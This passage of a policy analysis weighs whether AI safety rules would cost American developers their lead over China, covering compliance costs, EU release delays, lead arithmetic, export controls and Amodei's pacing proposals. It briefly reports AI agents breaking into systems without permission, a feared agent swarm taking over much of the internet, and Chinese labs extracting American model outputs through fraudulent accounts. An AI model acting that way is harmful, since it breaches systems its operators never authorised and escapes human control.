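Other researchers compared about 88,000 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. The disagreement isn't surprising, because during Italy's ban people could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

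This is weak evidence of how a rule would affect frontier developers today. The ban applied to users of AI, not its developers, and models have become far better at programming since 2023. Frontier developers also now use their own models for research, so a rule that stopped them from doing so could slow them much more than the ban slowed Italian programmers.

### What the rules cost a frontier developer

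Complying with the AI Act costs around €29,300 per system per year, according to an estimate that Song (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree in an article about the high-risk rules. That would be about 6% of annual spending for a start-up that spends €500,000 a year and sells one such system, but only 0.003% of the training budget for a developer that spends €1 billion on training a model. A frontier developer would also have other costs, because the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but these would have to be several hundred times the €29,300 estimate to reach even 1% of that training budget.

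California has published cost estimates for a different set of rules, which require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports the state's first-year estimate as $89 million to $354 million for all affected businesses combined. The range is wide because the state did not know how many businesses would have to comply. It expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

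Those estimates assume an average wage of $56.40 an hour for a mix of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. Engineers at a frontier developer may earn more than three times as much, but even ten of them working full time on compliance would cost very little compared with a large training run.

SB 53 is also much lighter than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the penalty could have reached $100 million. SB 53 requires no such audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours.

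For a frontier developer, delays are therefore likely to matter more than compliance costs. According to National Law Review, SB 53 requires a transparency report at or before the release of a new model. The company can write the report while engineers finish testing the model, so it delays the release only if it takes longer than the tests. If the developer needs a licence, however, it has to wait until the regulator decides, no matter how much money it has.

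### Models that reached Europe late

The most direct evidence about release dates comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these releases, 11% came out later in the EU than in the United States or never came out there. The figure for the UK was 7%.

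The researchers searched public sources for the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text-only models.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The Act had little chance to cause delays, because its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026).

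Public sources often contain little besides the company's own explanation for a delayed launch, and not everyone believes it. Google's AI-written search summaries launched in the United States in May 2024, but not in Europe then. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers thought American companies were holding products back to make a political point. The companies replied that they were just being prudent.

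Meta's decisions fit either explanation. It withheld models that handle more than text from the EU but planned to release them in the UK, whose data protection law is much the same. Meta suggested that the law was less of a problem than the time EU regulators took to interpret it, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The GovAI report likewise found that the EU enforced the law more aggressively and clarified it more slowly than the UK did. But Meta also had more to gain from pressuring the EU than the UK. And about 26% of its releases came late or not at all to the EU, the highest rate of the four companies, although all faced the same law. Differences in their products may explain some of this, but so may differences in their willingness to take legal risks or confront regulators.

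The European consumer organisation BEUC does not think a delay necessarily means the law is flawed. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports a BEUC spokesman as saying that companies should make their products comply with the law before selling them. Companies sometimes do comply, as X did when it agreed to stop using personal data from EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after Ireland's data protection regulator took it to court.

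Even if regulation caused all 56 of these cases, they would be weak evidence for the lost-lead argument, because the developers had usually finished the models and released them in America. The longest wait for a model that was the best available at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans. Anthropic lost some European subscriptions, but the delay did not hold up its researchers.

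### Faster progress under California's law

AI research in California seems to have accelerated after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which is evidence against the view that transparency rules slow research a great deal. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and benchmark scores.

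METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

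Anthropic is estimated to have progressed 1.9 times as fast under SB 53 as before, but the law could still have slowed it. If the law reduced the pace of research by 5%, the figure would have been 2.0 without it, and the confidence interval is far too wide to reveal such a small difference. A very large effect is harder to believe, because if the law halved the pace, Anthropic would otherwise have progressed 3.8 times as fast as before.

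Release dates are also a poor guide to how much regulation slows development. Californian companies kept releasing models in 2026, but a company can release models more often by dividing the same improvements into smaller steps. There is no good comparison group either, because SB 53 covers nearly all the leading American developers.

METR thinks AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it is very unsure. A rule that keeps a developer from using its newest model internally would therefore slow work on the next one. The tests that the draft SAFE AI Act would require before internal use could have this effect, depending on how long they took and how much better the new model was than the one researchers already had. A two-week test of a small upgrade would hardly matter, but six months without a model that doubled researchers' output would slow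 research considerably.

### Why Europe is behind

Opponents of AI regulation often point to Europe, which regulates more than the United States and has no developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. In a survey by the App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). But 44% of small American ones said the same, so most of the complaints cannot be about rules that only Europe has. Companies may also blame regulation for delays that had several causes.

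Europe fell behind before the rules that critics usually blame took effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Google bought DeepMind, then probably Europe's most promising AI company, in 2014. The two laws may still have widened the gap, and the fall in venture deals suggests that the GDPR did.

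Regulation that predates Europe's AI rules may also have slowed AI development there. Aghion and colleagues cite research that found larger high-tech sectors in less regulated countries. They also cite an argument that strict protection against dismissal discourages companies from adopting risky technologies, because companies that try them may need to change their workforce often. If so, much of the slowdown could remain even if Europe loosened its AI rules.

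Capital probably matters more than AI rules for frontier developers, because training a model costs much more than complying with the rules. But regulation can also affect access to capital, as American investors became less willing to lead European deals after the GDPR. Energy also puts Europe at a disadvantage, because data centres use a lot of electricity and European industry generally pays more for it than American industry does.

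The EU has about 450 million people, more than the United States, but they are spread across 27 countries with 24 official languages, which can slow a launch even if no regulator objects. The GovAI researchers attributed nine of the delays and non-releases mainly to causes other than regulation, including missing language support and a shortage of computing power.

Customer demand may also explain part of the difference. The App Association found that 57% of small American developers built AI assistants and similar apps for businesses, compared with 41% in the EU and UK. Such products make money sooner and are easier to expand. Stricter rules might discourage European developers from building them, but European businesses may also be less eager to buy them.

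Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law, but it still has no independent company on the scale of OpenAI, and Google still owns DeepMind. This suggests that repealing the AI Act would not be enough for Europe to catch up. The comparison doesn't show the effect of privacy law, because Britain kept a version of the GDPR.

### When rules can speed things up

Clear rules can save companies time. Suppose ten hospitals each want to run their own three-month safety test before they buy a diagnostic tool. If they all trusted a single official certificate, the developer would need to pass only one test. The tool would reach patients sooner, although the research behind it might not go any faster.

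European releases offer some support for this. Delays and non-releases became less common over time, and the GovAI report found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. This may be because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models, or because the companies had become more commercial, with better legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Jia, Jin and Wagman also suspected that uncertainty about how to comply with the GDPR put off some investors. That is a reason to write clearer rules sooner, but not necessarily more rules.

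There is less evidence that regulation helps by making customers more trusting. Janßen and colleagues cite studies in which companies lost some customers after the GDPR but made up for the loss by earning more from those who remained. Apps also became less intrusive, though this trend began before the law. Janßen and colleagues estimated that total app use would eventually fall by 30.6%, whereas it should have risen if people had valued less intrusive apps highly enough.

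Regulation might also encourage innovation directly. Aghion and colleagues note that one group of economists found more innovation in American states after those states made it harder to fire people. An engineer may put more effort into a risky idea if her employer can't take the idea and dismiss her. But other economists who studied the same changes in state law found that employment and productivity fell.

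## Whether slowing the leader hands over the lead

A developer can lose months to a rule and still be ahead afterwards. The lost-lead argument therefore needs more than evidence that regulation takes time. It works against a particular rule only if all five of these premises are true:

1. The rule slows the developers it binds.
2. Their rivals do not slow down as much.
3. The delay is longer than the lead.
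4. The new leader is less careful than the old one.
5. Who leads matters more than how fast everyone moves.

Existing rules seem to have slowed frontier research very little, but a stricter rule could slow it considerably. Whether the leader would then lose its lead depends on how far behind its rivals are and how much they rely on the leader. Whether a change of leader would make the world less safe is a separate question, which depends on how the rivals behave.

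Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made an early version of the argument when he warned that rules would slow everybody down in America, whereas "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". The newsletter Navigating AI Risks, which quoted him in about 2023, replied that the American lead was large enough to leave time for safety rules. It called the best Chinese alternative to ChatGPT subpar and argued that American export controls all but guaranteed that China could not get the chips to train the next generation of models. Chinese developers have trained several generations since then, so the same reply today would need newer evidence.

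### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead and a rule delays it by D months. If its followers carry on as before, they gain D months on it. But followers owe some of their progress to the leader, because they hire its staff, read its research and train on its models' outputs. When the leader's advances come later, this help comes later too. Call the share of the delay that passes to followers in this way σ. They then gain only (1 − σ)D, so

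remaining lead = L − (1 − σ)D.

The table uses made-up values to illustrate the formula, starting from a lead of three months.

| Delay | Lead left if σ = 0 | Lead left if σ = 0.5 | Lead left if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | None; followers are 3 months ahead | None; the two are level | 0.6 months |

A leader with a lead of L can delay for at most L/(1 − σ) without falling behind. With a three-month lead, that is three months if followers learn nothing from the leader (σ = 0) and seven and a half months if σ is 0.6.

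Treating σ as constant makes long delays look safer than they are. A follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy, so σ should shrink as the gap closes. A leader that expected to keep 0.6 months of its lead after a six-month delay could easily lose its whole lead.

The value of σ also depends on how many companies a rule covers. If Anthropic alone slows down, Chinese developers can learn from OpenAI and Google instead and are delayed very little, but they have nobody better to copy if every American frontier developer slows down. Each month of delay should therefore shrink the United States' lead less under an industry-wide rule than it would shrink a single company's lead if that company slowed down alone.

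### How far behind the followers are

The best recent measurement of the lead compares open-weight models with proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December and found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached it. That open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

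The size of this gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell further behind over the next 29 days because nobody released a better open-weight model. If the next one took six months to arrive, the gap would grow to about eight months before it narrowed again. The 93-day figure is therefore a snapshot, though earlier releases suggest it is fairly typical. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95.

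Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, which means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that in tests by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

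Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long, and the spread of results gives this complaint some force. A government worried about cyberattacks might have twice as much time to spare as one worried about general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the best models answer nearly every question on an old test, it can no longer measure how far ahead they are.

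It is also hard to tell whether the gap is closing. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But a similar forecast has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days with a related index. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout.

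American frontier companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index of general capability, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic set a new record with Claude Fable 5.2. A delay of a few weeks could easily push one of these companies out of first place at home without letting China catch up with the United States.

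### Why public releases may give the wrong lead

Raschka compares release dates, but a company may have a model for months before releasing it. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January, tests it, and releases it in March. A Chinese developer finishes an equally good one in May and releases it the same day. The release dates are two months apart, but the American company was four months ahead.

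Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This has happened with some capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, so a comparison of publicly available models would leave it out. Safety precautions can also make the lead look smaller than it is. If an American company spends an extra month on safeguards before a release, the public gap shrinks by a month even though the company's research hasn't slowed.

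The error can also go the other way, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is China's best open-weight model but perhaps not its best model. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observed that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. A lab that does this could be closer to the frontier than its public weights suggest. The paper put the American lead over the top Chinese labs at "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain.

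For a law that limits internal research, the best measure of the lead would be the date each lab first had a model of a given ability, released or not. Outsiders don't have those dates. Until they do, three months is a reasonable working estimate of the general lead over China, though the true lead might well be six.

### How much followers learn from the leader

Nobody has measured σ, but there is good reason to think it is above zero. Anthropic's paper describes how Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The labs then train their own models on those outputs, a technique called distillation. The paper also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" on which the country's labs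 depend.

Anthropic competes with these labs and wants the government to restrain them, so it has a reason to emphasise how much they copy. But recent events fit its account. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation. If Z.ai could do without the outputs of American models, better defences would not delay it. However, the report also attributes the delay to a new American chip rule, and it does not estimate how much each contributed.

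Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is evidence that followers can also manage without much copying. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the Chinese model was strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier and had never put it on general sale, so Z.ai had little chance to train on its answers. Z.ai may have learned from other American models in the meantime, and knowing that something is possible can remove much of a rival's doubt. Still, restricting access to the leading model did not keep a follower from reaching similar abilities within months.

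Followers may also use American models as research assistants. If a rule made a developer wait before using its own new model for research but let it sell the model in the meantime, a Chinese lab with a fraudulent account could use the model to speed up its work before the developer could. During the waiting period, the rule would not slow followers and might even help them. A sensible version would also restrict outside access to the model for AI research, at least until the waiting period ended.

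Chinese developers are also constrained by their own government. Navigating AI Risks noted that China has required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms since 2022, and that President Xi Jinping's 2021 crackdown on technology companies cut their market value by about $1 trillion. Schmidt's claim that China does not stop things because of regulation was therefore wrong even then. But this doesn't mean China would slow down if America did, which is the subject of the second premise.

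### Export controls and the size of the lead

The United States can also protect its lead by slowing its rivals. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If a safety rule delays the leader by D months and export controls delay followers by E months, the remaining lead is L − (1 − σ)D + E. With a three-month lead, a six-month delay from the safety rule and no spillover, export controls that delayed Chinese labs by six months would keep the lead at three months.

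The United States has far more computing power than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

This advantage has not yet produced a long lead in models. The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, but Chinese open-weight models have still come out only a few months behind the best American models. Anthropic blames distillation and loopholes in the controls. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on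 American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Export law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not the rental of computing power over the internet.

The government closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

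- A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that export law uses for chips. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that level. Linked data centres count as one.
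- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying American companies there are exempt.

A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, but training one large model that way would be much harder.

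The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. If Moonshot went a year without a new release and no other lab published a better open-weight model, the public gap would reach about 14 months by the time Kimi's successor arrived. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lower figure of up to nine months.

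These are forecasts from the rule's first week, before existing data centres had to cut off any customers. Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule loosened has reason to describe the damage as severe. But Chinese labs are short of alternatives. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule and the American labs' defences against distillation as attacks on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

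Anthropic claimed, in a paper that predates the rule, that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is possible, but Chinese labs have so far found ways around each round of controls. Controls may also encourage China to build a chip industry that does not need American technology. Anthropic sees little evidence that this will work soon, and the estimates for Huawei support that view for the next year or two.

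Stopping distillation lengthens the lead, but it also lowers σ, since followers who no longer copy the leader don't slow down when it does. The longer lead can still outweigh the lower σ. With a three-month lead and σ at 0.6, the leader can be delayed seven and a half months before it loses its lead. With a 12-month lead and no spillover, it can be delayed a year.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

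Amodei thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly, so that work on risks could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

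He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
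3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels, and thought coordinated pacing could achieve this without sacrificing America's lead. But if that lead is three months and only the American companies slowed, a 12-month delay would keep them ahead only if σ were above 0.75, and a two-year delay only if σ were above 0.875. His plan therefore depends on widening the lead first or getting China to slow down too. Export controls might eventually widen the lead, but Anthropic hoped in its paper for this by 2028, and the swarm Amodei described could arrive in 2027.

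Amodei's (2026) second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, is more specific and sets out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. He considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

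Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic has started with milder measures of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is delaying the start of training by six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will use the time to better protect the next models' weights and to work on alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. No safety or security incident prompted the decision.

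The company has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research on future ones, a policy Amodei called an experiment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that a six-week delay could matter against other American companies. Against China, it is roughly the 1.5-month delay in the table above, which leaves at least half of a three-month lead. The US would probably lose less than that, because OpenAI and Google would still be at the frontier and Anthropic's researchers would keep working.

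### How much delay the proposals would cause

A six-week delay to training does not make dangerous capabilities arrive six weeks later. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much various measures would slow progress towards two milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and, later, one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

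| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, postponing the training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods while they wait, so they can make up much of the time later. A waiting period has a larger effect because it holds up the research itself, and does so again with each new AI model.

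These figures are medians from very wide distributions. The calculation for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A company that could avoid the rule by making many small improvements would lose less time.

Lifland's estimates can be used to test the third premise on an actual proposal. If the longer waiting period delayed American developers by two months and Chinese ones not at all, a three-month lead would shrink to one month. By the later milestone, the delay would have grown to between 3.5 and 5 months, putting Chinese developers up to two months ahead. If Chinese developers were delayed half as much as American ones, the United States would still be two to five weeks ahead at that point. If its true lead were six months, it would stay ahead in all of these cases. The proposed delay is therefore roughly the longest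 the United States could accept without losing its present lead, and better knowledge of private models could show whether it would keep that lead.

### The objection that slowing down is a gift to China

Critics of the September essay thought the United States had no lead to spare. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) described slowing down as "an act of painful self-sabotage". In Leavy's view, a country can win the AI race by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan requires someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Meanwhile, people downloaded China's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology.

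The lead formula doesn't capture the good point about open-weight models. A law that required developers to keep control of their most capable models would make it hard for an American company to publish one. But China took the lead in open-weight models with no such law in place. Ergo was already about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, so the United States would need to do more than reject pacing to win back that market.

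Whether a slowdown would let China overtake the United States in the race to superintelligence depends on how long the delay is. Anthropic's current measures would not put China ahead on any plausible estimate of the American lead, but a two-year slowdown by American companies alone very likely would. It is therefore misleading to call both a gift to China.

Amodei addresses the objection briefly in his second essay. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He wants three bills passed, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports all three and agrees with Amodei's answer, but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy. The company tries to stay at the frontier so that others will imitate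 its safety practices, and this also encourages others to race.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This supports a higher σ, because if Anthropic's progress speeds up its competitors, some of its delay should slow them down. He also says that a company can set an example without being the leader, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying so hard to be first.

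### The objection that a domestic slowdown is too short

The AI Futures Project objects for the opposite reason. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. He does not expect researchers to work out how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in the next year or two, even with AI's help. Since America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

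If his estimate of the time required is right, the arithmetic strongly supports him. Suppose alignment needs a five-year slowdown. With a three-month lead, American developers could stay ahead only if their followers were slowed by at least 95% as much. Even with a two-year lead, the figure would be 60%, and followers would have run out of things to copy long before the five years were over. How much time safety research needs is much harder to establish than the size of the lead, and Amodei evidently thinks it needs less.

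Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government did what it could to slow China. He would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than follow Amodei's suggestion to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

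Lifland and Anthropic disagree about what would bring China to an agreement. Anthropic argues in its paper that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, so slowing down first would weaken the American position. Lifland thinks a pause would make the American offer credible. Neither has strong evidence, since the two governments have never negotiated a limit on AI progress. They have taken one smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises.

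An agreement that both countries kept would make the second premise false, because China would slow down as much as the United States. A large lead would still help protect the United States against cheating. If American developers slowed down by five years and Chinese developers secretly slowed down by only four, China would gain a year. An American lead of three months would become a Chinese lead of nine months, while an American lead of 18 months would shrink to six.

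## Whether the rival would be less careful, and how much that matters

If a rule makes a developer lose its lead, the result is more dangerous only if the new leader is less careful and its carelessness does more harm than the slower pace prevents. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be more dangerous for two reasons. In a passage of his September essay that Bauschard quotes, he wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he added, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

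Amodei's first reason is about how well a company controls the AI it builds, and his second is about what a government does with AI that works. A rival might be much worse than the leader on one and about the same on the other.

### What makes a developer careful

People who warn of less scrupulous rivals seldom say what they mean by it. Outsiders can at least partly check five things:

- **Testing before release.** Does the company look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, before customers or its own staff start using a model?
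- **Protection against misuse.** How often does the model comply with harmful requests, and how easily can a user defeat its safeguards?
- **Security of model weights.** How hard would it be for a spy or a criminal to copy the trained model?
- **Openness about incidents.** Does the company tell the authorities and the public when something goes wrong?
- **Political use.** Does the company help a government censor, spy on or attack people?

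A company that publishes its weights gives up much of its protection against misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Once the weights are public, securing them against theft also serves no purpose. Publishing weights counts against several leading Chinese developers, but also against Mistral and against Amazon, which has released the weights of Ergo.

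Disclosing problems can make a company look less safe than one that has the same problems and keeps quiet. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026) cited both disclosures as signs that American AI was exceeding its developers' intended limits.

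### What China requires of its developers

China has had binding national rules for chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites people to subvert the state or damages the country's image. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, some visible and some hidden in the file.

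Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessments, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and separatism to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable.

Chinese companies test models before release, but much of that testing protects the ruling party. A filter that blocks questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre makes nobody safer, but building it gives engineers practice in making a model refuse requests. They could use the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas.

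The 2023 measures do not require a company to find out whether its model could help with a biological weapon or escape human control. They also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered testing accidents like those that American developers had in 2026. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is nonbinding guidance. Even California's disclosure law, SB 53, requires more on catastrophic risks.

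### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, one of them a professor in Beijing, graded the companies in six areas. The overall score works like an American grade average, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

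| Company | Home country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
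| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading American developers are well ahead of all three Chinese ones, which supports Amodei. The gap is widest in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. None of the Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the reviewers criticised them for "complete passivity" in leaving extreme risks to the government.

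But nationality explains only part of the ranking. The American company xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, partly because its Grok model had reportedly produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Mistral came last, despite the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had also found that the clearest divide was between the top three and the other companies, including Meta and xAI.

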